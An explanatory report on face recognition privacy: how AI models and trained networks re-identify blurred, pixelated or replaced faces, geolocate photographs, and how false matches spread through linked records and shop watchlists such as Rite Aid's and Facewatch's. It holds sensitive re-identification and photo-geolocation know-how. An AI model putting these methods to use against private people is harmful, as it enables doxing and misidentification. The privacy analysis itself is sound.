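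Half of the pairs showed the same person. If the best model's errors on Labeled Faces in the Wild were split evenly between same-person and different-person pairs, it would wrongly match about one stranger in 15, far too many for a search of even a few hundred people. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that open models depend heavily on having several pictures of each person. At the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common, two of the better models had error rates of 10% to 11% with many pictures per person and about 35% with single pictures. These models were fairly small, and the large commercial models of 2026 may do better.

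A general model can also recognise a well-known face without a gallery, because it has learned the face from its training data. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) showed models 40 recognisable faces and asked whether a suggested name matched each one. Kimi-K3 answered yes to 87.5% of the right names and 10% of the wrong ones, while Qwen3.6-27B answered yes to 82.5% and 0%. Confirming a suggested name is easier than producing one. The results also do not measure how well models recognise private people, who rarely appear in training data with their names.

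When a picture is poor, a model may guess somebody famous. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to identify Leonardo DiCaprio in a disguised picture. The model named Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson, and made different guesses when asked again. The paper warns that one wrong answer does not prove a disguise works, since the next attempt may be right.

Companies can train their models to refuse to identify people in photographs. OpenAI tested an early image-reading model, GPT-4V, on photographs of celebrities, politicians and its own employees, using the employees as stand-ins for private people. It could make the model refuse to identify them more than 98% of the time. This rate measures how well the restriction works, but the model may still be able to recognise the faces.

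### Blurred and pixelated faces

People who publish a photograph can try to prevent a match by pixelating or blurring the faces in it. Pixelation divides a face into squares and fills each square with its average colour. Both methods remove detail, as accidental blur does, but they follow a fixed procedure, so an attacker can apply the same procedure to clear photographs and train a network on the results.

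In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) tested whether a network could identify people whose faces had been obscured. They used two collections, one of 40 people and one of 530 celebrities. For each method of obscuring faces, they trained a network on obscured pictures of everyone in the collection, then tested it on other pictures of the same people. The network learned what each person looked like after pixelation or blurring, without restoring the original face.

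| How the face was hidden | Candidates | First guess right | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hidden | 530 | 75% | 0.2% |
| Pixelated to 14 by 14 squares | 530 | 58% | 0.2% |
| Not hidden | 40 | 95% | 2.5% |
| Pixelated to about 6 by 7 squares | 40 | 96% | 2.5% |
| YouTube's face blurring | 40 | 58% | 2.5% |

Pixelating the celebrities' faces reduced the network's correct answers by less than a quarter. The right name was among its first five guesses 72% of the time. McPherson and colleagues could not identify the blurred faces by eye, so a publisher who checks a picture that way may be too confident that the faces are hidden. In the newspaper photograph they use as an example, the faces of police officers on a raid were pixelated with smaller squares than those in the celebrity test.

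The 40-person test is the weaker of the two because it had only two test photographs of each person, and the one-point gain from pixelation amounts to a single picture. The networks were also simple by today's standards and failed to identify a quarter of the celebrities even when nothing hid their faces.

A solid black box replaces every pixel underneath, so if it covers the whole face, no software can recover the face from that picture. The hair, body and background remain visible unless the box covers them too.

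### Fifty candidates or ten million

Software that can recognise a blurred face among 50 known people may still fail to find it among millions. Suppose blurring damages a face so badly that 1% of strangers score higher than the right person. With 49 strangers in the gallery, about one stranger outranks the right person in every two searches, so the right person often comes first. In a gallery of 10 million, about 100,000 people would outrank the right person, even with the same software and picture.

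The tests of 40 and 530 people were easier than a search of the web in other ways too. Everyone in the test pictures was among the candidates, whereas a web search may not include the person in the photograph. McPherson and colleagues also had eight clear photographs of each person for training in the smaller collection and more than 100 on average in the larger one, while a stranger's face may appear online only once.

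However, many of the people who most need to hide are sought by someone who already has a short list of candidates. Blurring may protect a face from a stranger with a search engine but not from someone with such a list. For example, an employer who wants to know which of 50 workers spoke to a journalist already has their names and staff photographs, and the operator of a social network knows who a member's friends are.

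### Replacing the face

Newer methods change the face but keep the picture looking natural. Some add faint patterns to the pixels that are meant to mislead a matcher, some add make-up, and some replace the face with a synthetic one.

*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 such methods on 99,928 photographs of 2,069 people. It used three modern matchers, set to a false match rate of one in 1,000, and counted a success when a matcher no longer linked the altered face to the original. Three methods succeeded for 93% to 96% of faces, seven for at most 27% (three of those for fewer than 1%), and the other two did not hide anyone.

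One of the two failures, Adv-Makeup, changes the area around the eyes, but the picture still looks the same as the original. DiffAM, which also adds make-up, did poorly, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to its developers tuning it against older matchers. They think many earlier studies reported good privacy because they tested against a single matcher, often an outdated one. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of 112 methods, likewise found no standard test.

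The success rates of 93% to 96% are hard to translate into a risk for one person. At the lower rate, 7% of faces still matched. The test was strict because Wei and colleagues compared each altered face with the photograph it came from, which should be easier to match than a picture from another day. But they used ordinary matchers that had not trained on altered faces, and such training made the attack on pixelated faces work.

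Other recent tests give much better results for complete replacement. *NullFace* (2025) reports that a matcher re-identified only about 0.1% of people after its method had replaced the whole face, and still below 0.4% after an attempt to reverse the process. The developers chose that attack themselves, and a different one might re-identify more people.

*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) tested three matchers, again at an FMR of one in 1,000. They recognised 91% to 99.6% of people in unaltered photographs, but fewer than 2% after any of three earlier methods had replaced the faces. One of those methods, G2Face, hid about 99% of people in this test but at most 27% in Wei and colleagues' test.

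The choice of comparison photograph probably explains part of this gap. Wei and colleagues used the originals, but the 2025 test must have used different photographs of each person, because matchers would not miss 9% of unaltered faces when comparing identical files. The difference is still very large, and a publisher should not rely on a developer's figure without an independent test.

Some replacement methods are also designed to let an authorised user restore the original face. The 2025 paper reports that matchers could again identify people from the faces its method restored. Anyone else who gains the same access could also restore the faces and identify people.

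### Cues outside the face

Clothing, build, companions and surroundings can identify someone whose face is completely hidden. The system in Oh and colleagues' *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (2016) uses the body and the rest of the scene to identify people with obscured heads in social media photographs. It also analyses untagged photographs together, so that recognising someone in one helps with the others. Oh and colleagues varied how many tagged pictures of each person the system had, to see how far people could protect themselves by tagging less.

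McPherson and colleagues report that, in the closest comparison they could make, their network was 18% more accurate on blurred faces than Oh and colleagues' system. The comparison favours their network, because they used portraits of 40 people, whereas Oh and colleagues used photo albums and matched people across different events.

Clothing is most useful for linking photographs from the same day. If a party guest's face is hidden in one picture and visible in another, a matching jacket connects the two. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) tested a body matcher on pictures of 1,501 people and found that it relied heavily on colour. In one example, a slight change of colour misled it, so a change of clothes might too.

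Altering the whole body makes it harder to link a photograph to a person. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), researchers used 1,400 unaltered pictures to search 5,332 anonymised ones. Anonymisation reduced by 73% the share of searches that ranked the right person first. Blurring reduced that share further, to 9.4%, but badly damaged the pictures. The researchers warn that acquaintances may still recognise someone by their build and pose.

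AI models can also work out where someone took a photograph. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 pictures in California, including selfies and pictures of private homes, and asked 13 models for the address. They counted an answer as precise if it was within 564 metres of the true location, the limit in California's privacy law. Models that reason step by step gave a precise answer for about 12% of pictures with one guess and 15% with three. GPT-5 reached 22% with three guesses. Excluding the Claude models, which often gave no usable address, the reasoning models were about twice as accurate as 268 people with little or no experience of the task.

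The models did worse on private homes than on public places, and worst when the only clue was a reflection. *GeoCloak* (2026) points out that deleting the GPS coordinates stored in a photograph does not prevent the models from working out where it was taken, because they use what is visible in the picture.

Knowing where a photograph was taken can reduce millions of candidates to a few thousand. A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre. Suppose 5,000 people live there and the photograph shows one of them at home. To be 95% sure of a candidate, a searcher would need a likelihood ratio of about 95,000. A search of the whole United States would require about 6.5 billion. A face too blurred for a national search might therefore be clear enough for a search of the neighbourhood. The smaller search fails if the person was only visiting, or if the model chose the wrong neighbourhood,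 as GPT-5 did for most pictures.

### Whether poor photographs protect people

One reply to these findings is that most pictures of strangers are too poor to search, and the high miss rates on surveillance footage support this. Even with cooperative volunteers and a webcam, Acquisti and colleagues failed to identify two-thirds of people. Today, a stranger with only a holiday picture and a search engine probably couldn't identify someone in the background.

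The same person is easier to identify if other pictures exist. Guests at a wedding may publish hundreds of photographs, and a searcher needs only one in which the face is sharp. Clothes and companions can then connect that person to the blurred figure in the others. A searcher with a short list of possible names may not need the sharp picture, as the results for pixelated celebrities suggest.

Poor image quality also does little to protect people from being mistaken for someone else. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a face recognition search with a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face.

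The protection may also weaken over time, because photographs stay online while matchers improve. Acquisti and colleagues cite US government tests in which the best matcher missed 54% of true matches in 1997 and 0.3% in 2010, at an FMR of one in 1,000. The tests used different photographs, so better software may not explain all of the improvement. Future matchers may make better use of the detail in a photograph, and the named photographs needed for a match may appear years after the unnamed one.

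## How errors spread through linked records

A false match does more harm when a system saves it. The name, address or accusation attached to one photograph then becomes linked to every other photograph in the same record, and later readers may see the match without its similarity score. Comparing whole collections can create many such errors, because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of photographs.

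### Comparing whole collections

Suppose two organisations each have photographs of 10,000 people. Comparing every photograph in one collection with every photograph in the other takes 100 million comparisons. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, this gives about 100 false links.

Comparing every photograph in a collection with every other also produces false links. A collection of 100,000 photographs contains about five billion pairs, so a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 5,000 false links. If these fell at random, nearly one photograph in ten would have at least one false link. Doubling the collection would quadruple the number of false links to about 20,000.

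The share of false links depends on how many people appear in both collections. If 500 of the 10,000 do and the system finds 450 of them, about 18% of its links are false. With the same software and threshold, if only 20 do and it finds 18, about 85% of its links are false.

To expect only one false link among 100,000 photographs, an operator would need a false match rate (FMR) of one in five billion. That is about the strictest rate at which the two best algorithms in NIST's 2021 test still missed few people.

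*Clustering Millions of Faces by Identity* (2016) added 13,233 labelled faces to 123 million unlabelled ones, grouped them all by identity, and used the labelled faces to measure accuracy. The grouping scored 0.27 on the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most linked pairs are right and most photographs of the same person are linked. Accuracy was much higher on small collections. Matchers have improved greatly since 2016, but the number of possible pairs still grows with the square of the collection's size.

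### Groups joined by one bad photograph

Grouping photographs by chains of matches can merge two people because of one false link. Dai and colleagues had to avoid this when they cleaned a benchmark. In an invented example, the threshold for a match is 0.40, and Maya and Nora have four photographs each. Each woman's photographs score above 0.60 with one another and below 0.10 with the other woman's. Someone then adds a blurred picture of Maya, which scores 0.46 with one of her photographs, 0.41 with a slightly blurred one of Nora, and below 0.40 with the rest.

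| Rule for grouping | Result | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: link every pair above the threshold | all nine photographs form one group | merges different people |
| Closest match: join only the group of the most similar photograph | the blurred picture joins Maya's group | splits one person into several groups |
| Every member: score above the threshold with the whole group | the blurred picture stays alone | leaves out poor or old photographs |
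| Verified merge: compare several photographs from both groups before joining them | the two women stay apart | fails if the matcher itself is poor |

Requiring a match with every photograph in a group prevents most false mergers, but it rejects more correct photographs as the group grows. If a new photograph of the right person has a 95% chance of matching each of 20 existing ones, and these chances are independent, it matches all 20 only 36% of the time. Real scores are not independent, so fewer correct photographs would probably be rejected.

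Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, compared three of these rules on written records. In one example, a record containing only the name "Sakura Sushi" matches a restaurant in Portland and another in Seattle because it has no address or phone number to contradict either match. A blurred or covered face can similarly connect two people because it lacks the details that would tell them apart.

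The table gives the F-measure for four of their six test collections.

| Records | Closest match | Chain | Verified merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,879 academic references | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 3,054 settlements | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 193,750 music records | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 5 million general records | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Chaining worked well on the references, where it reunited records that the closest-match rule had left apart. On the two largest collections, it merged so many unrelated records that almost no linked pair was right. Pavani and colleagues conclude that chaining is safe when more than 90% of linked pairs are right beforehand, and disastrous when fewer than 50% are. Their settlement data do not fit the first part of that conclusion, because about 99% of pairs were right under the closest-match rule but only 72% were after chaining.

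Requiring more confidence to match records with few details also helped somewhat. On the music collection, it raised the share of records that belonged to their group's main entity from 77.7% to 86.1%. A face-grouping program could likewise set a higher threshold for poor photographs.

Most poor-quality photographs probably do not link one person's records to another's. *Linkage Based Face Clustering via Graph Convolution Network* (2019) reports that the faces its method left ungrouped were mostly blurred, in profile or of low resolution. But when records are linked in a chain, a single bad photograph can merge two groups.

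### Ruling out impossible links

Some false links can be ruled out without comparing faces. *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (2017) grouped the faces within each Flickr account by chaining, but first listed pairs that the program was not allowed to link. It also discarded groups of fewer than three faces.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a 17-day pilot on a farm in Zimbabwe, where six cameras filmed the site and software merged sightings so that one child would not generate dozens of reports. The software originally merged sightings whose faces had a similarity score of at least 0.62. In a check of 675 pairs of different people, the median score was 0.54 and one pair in a hundred scored above 0.715, so the threshold was well within the range of scores for different people. Raising it to 0.75 increased the share of correct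 mergers in a labelled sample from 50% to 67%.

The software did not merge two groups if any sighting in one overlapped in time with any sighting in the other, because one person cannot be two figures at once. It had to check whole groups because checking only single pairs could link sighting A to B and B to C, which would put A and C together even though the cameras had recorded them at the same moment.

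Before the developers added a further safeguard, the software occasionally merged the records of two children who were on screen together, so one child was hidden in the other's record. It also once filed a report that labelled a person "child" although it had re-estimated their age at 29. It had recalculated the age from the combined record but copied the label from an earlier step.

### Chains of links

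A searcher may need several links to reach a name. Suppose a jacket connects a blurred guest at a party to a sharp picture from the same evening. The face in that picture matches a dating profile under a pseudonym, and the profile photograph matches a named social media account. If each link has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

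or about 73%. With seven such links it falls to 48%. To be 95% sure of all three links, the searcher would need each one to be about 98.3% reliable.

The links may not be independent. If three links are each right 90% of the time and one poor photograph causes all the errors, the errors happen together and the whole chain could be right 90% of the time. If the errors never coincide, the chain is right 70% of the time. Both figures assume that 90% is the chance that a link is right once the system has made it, which a matcher's benchmark accuracy does not measure.

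A wrong link also affects every entry in the two records it joins. Linking a record with 12 entries to one with 15 creates 180 false pairings between the entries of two different people. A later search can then find an address or an old accusation that seems to support the original match, although it is in the record only because of that match.

### Narrowing the candidates

Side information, such as a list of contacts, reduces the number of strangers who could produce a false match. The search of 1.6 million people described earlier gave an average of 1.6 false matches. At the same FMR of one in a million, a search of 500 acquaintances of a party's host gives an average of 0.0005.

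Relatives and people of similar age and ancestry would raise the FMR within such a list. Even if it rose a hundredfold, the search would produce only 0.05 false matches on average. But the list does not help if the photograph shows a guest who is not on it.

*VISTA* (2026), a system for grouping faces in long videos, uses details such as clothing and hair only when the similarity score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. It does not use clothing and hair if too much time separates two appearances. It also gives these details less weight when the face is blurred or dark, because the AI model that describes them may then report details that are not there.

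### When coincidences count as evidence

After a face match, an investigator may look for other details that fit, such as a car, a workplace or a visit to the right town. These details support the match only if the investigator decided in advance which ones to check.

Suppose each detail fits one stranger in 100, independently of the others. The chance that a stranger fits three details chosen in advance is one in a million. If the investigator instead checks 100 details and accepts any three that fit, the chance is about 8%. Even if the right person always passed both tests, the likelihood ratio would be only about 12 for the second, compared with a million for the first.

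*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) applies this reasoning to screening whole populations. In the main example, a system monitors 1,000 details, each of which fits an innocent person 0.5% of the time. The chance of fitting 15 particular details is about 3 in 10^35. But there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 details from 1,000, and if the system flags people for fitting any 15, each of these combinations can trigger an alert. An innocent person fits five details on average and has a 0.0226% chance of fitting at least 15. In a city of a million innocent people, that gives about 226 false alerts.

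As in a gallery search, the chance that an alert is right also depends on how many real targets there are. If Pollanen's city had ten targets and the system flagged all of them, about 4% of alerts would be right. By contrast, a full DNA profile has around a one-in-a-trillion chance of fitting an innocent person. A search of a million profiles would then produce about 0.000001 false matches on average, so a match remains strong evidence.

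Many weak coincidences can corroborate a face match if they are independent and hardly any innocent person would fit them all. Related details add much less evidence. Someone who lives near the culprit may use the same bus stop, shop and gym, but these are largely one coincidence. Pollanen estimates that 10,000 location cells across a city could provide only as much information as 64 independent ones.

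More data can worsen a system that flags people based on how many details match. If it checks 100 details and each has a 1% chance of matching an innocent person, that person will match one on average. If the number of details grows by 50% a year, the average reaches five after about four years. A rule that flags anyone with five matches would by then flag a large share of the population.

Pollanen's claim that no change of threshold can prevent this failure beyond a certain scale is too strong for the main example. By the same calculation, requiring 20 coincidences instead of 15 would cut the expected false alerts from 226 to about 0.3, although the system would also miss more real targets. Nobody has tested Pollanen's mathematical model on a working surveillance system.

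### Who bears each error

Even a correct link harms someone who had reason to stay unidentified, and the harm grows with what the record contains. Recognising a guest at a party reveals how they spent one evening, but linking the same face to a dating profile and an employer reveals much more, as the identification experiments on dating profiles showed.

A false link adds one person's history to the record of someone else, who may never have been near the camera and often has no way of knowing that the record exists. The error can also affect the person whose history was misplaced, like the child in Zimbabwe whose sightings were merged into another child's record.

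A missed link can harm people if others wrongly assume they can't be traced. Suppose a charity wants to publish 1,000 blurred photographs of refugees and first runs them through a face search. If 200 of the refugees have a named photograph online and the search misses half of them, it will return nothing for 900 people, but 100 of those people could still be found.

People are also more likely to be falsely linked when a system holds more data about them. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 innocent people, under a rule that flags anyone who fits at least three of 100 details. If heavier surveillance makes each detail four times as likely to fit people in one neighbourhood, the rule produces about 32,300 false alerts there and about 1,400 in the other.

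### Rite Aid's watchlist

The largest documented set of false links outside policing comes from the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. Its watchlist included tens of thousands of people it accused of committing or attempting crimes. Managers told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the pictures were poor stills or phone photographs. Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

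One picture in Rite Aid's system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days, from New York to Seattle. Staff in the Bronx added another picture in May 2020, and it produced more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area. Four alerts put the person in shops in both New York and California within 24 hours. A simple check of the time and distance between alerts could have raised doubts about many of them, but the FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not even track which alerts were false.

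A complaint against Rite Aid alleged that staff followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families. CBS News reports that those allegedly searched included an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid settled the complaint, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports 225,972,004 face scans in 25 supermarkets during 2024, with 1,742 alerts and 1,208 confirmed matches. The other 534 alerts (31%) were unconfirmed, though not necessarily false, and amounted to about one in 420,000 scans. Two trained staff members checked each alert, according to RNZ (2025), and the commissioner found the trial lawful, partly because of such safeguards.

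### Later cases in British shops

Several recent British cases involving Facewatch, which supplies face recognition to shops, show that an accurate face match can still lead to a false accusation. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* describes how staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff accused Byron Long of having stolen goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. The system had recognised him correctly, but camera footage showed that he had paid and that the accusation attached to his face was false.

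In other cases, staff approached the wrong customer. Warren Rajah had to leave a Sainsbury's in London after staff mistakenly thought the system had flagged him, according to GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store*. In August 2026, managers at the chain's East Dulwich branch wrongly challenged Matt Arnold at a self-service checkout. Asian Trader reports that Sainsbury's blamed human error and suspended the system there, while Facewatch said its technology was "not at fault".

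Shoppers who are wrongly accused often cannot tell what went wrong. Donaldson (2026), in *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him*, writes that Home Bargains ejected 67-year-old Ian Clayton after wrongly connecting him to a theft. The error could have been a false match or a false watchlist entry. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes how staff at a Budgens accused a woman of stealing meat the week before, although she had not visited the shop for months.

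Nobody knows how common these errors are, because the companies do not publish the necessary figures. Big Brother Watch's *The Guardian* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's report, says the campaign group had been in contact with 21 wrongly flagged people over the past year. It also cites a former security guard who said shops had put innocent people on watchlists out of malice. A more accurate matcher would flag anyone listed this way more reliably.

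The systems are spreading. Sainsbury's plans to use face recognition in 200 shops. Big Brother Watch's *Daily Mail* (2026), another press summary, reports that Tesco will search recorded images in 3,000 shops and adopt Auror, a crime intelligence platform.

### Correcting and deleting false links

People can challenge a false link only if they know about it. Rite Aid told its staff not to reveal the system to customers. The settlement that the FTC proposed in December 2023, which applies only to Rite Aid, banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies to do the same. If Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must notify people when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them. It must also investigate complaints and answer them in writing.

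In Britain, data protection law lets people ask what a company holds about them, have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, have it deleted. But WinFuture's *Ladendiebstahl* (2026) reports that wrongly accused shoppers must hand over more personal data to learn why the system flagged them, with no guarantee that the company will remove their faces from the list. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph. The British regulator called the shoppers' accounts distressing but took no immediate action against the company. In New Zealand, people can complain to the Privacy Commissioner if they cannot settle the matter with the shop.

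The right remedy depends on the error. Deleting the entry would help someone like Long, whose own face was on the list with a false accusation. Someone who merely resembles a thief has no entry to delete, and the thief's entry will keep producing false alerts. The shop could raise the threshold, replace a poor picture or remove the thief's entry. It could also store the innocent person's face as a known exception, but that person would have to accept being in the database to stop the accusations.

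A correction also has to reach every copy. British law requires an organisation that corrects or deletes personal data to tell those it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But an officer may act on an alert before a correction arrives. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company will soon alert police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters.

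Undoing a merger is easiest if the system has stored each link separately, with its source photographs, score and date. If a false link joined a record of 12 entries to one of 15, deleting that link restores both records. If the system saved only the combined record, someone has to work out which person each of the 27 entries belongs to.
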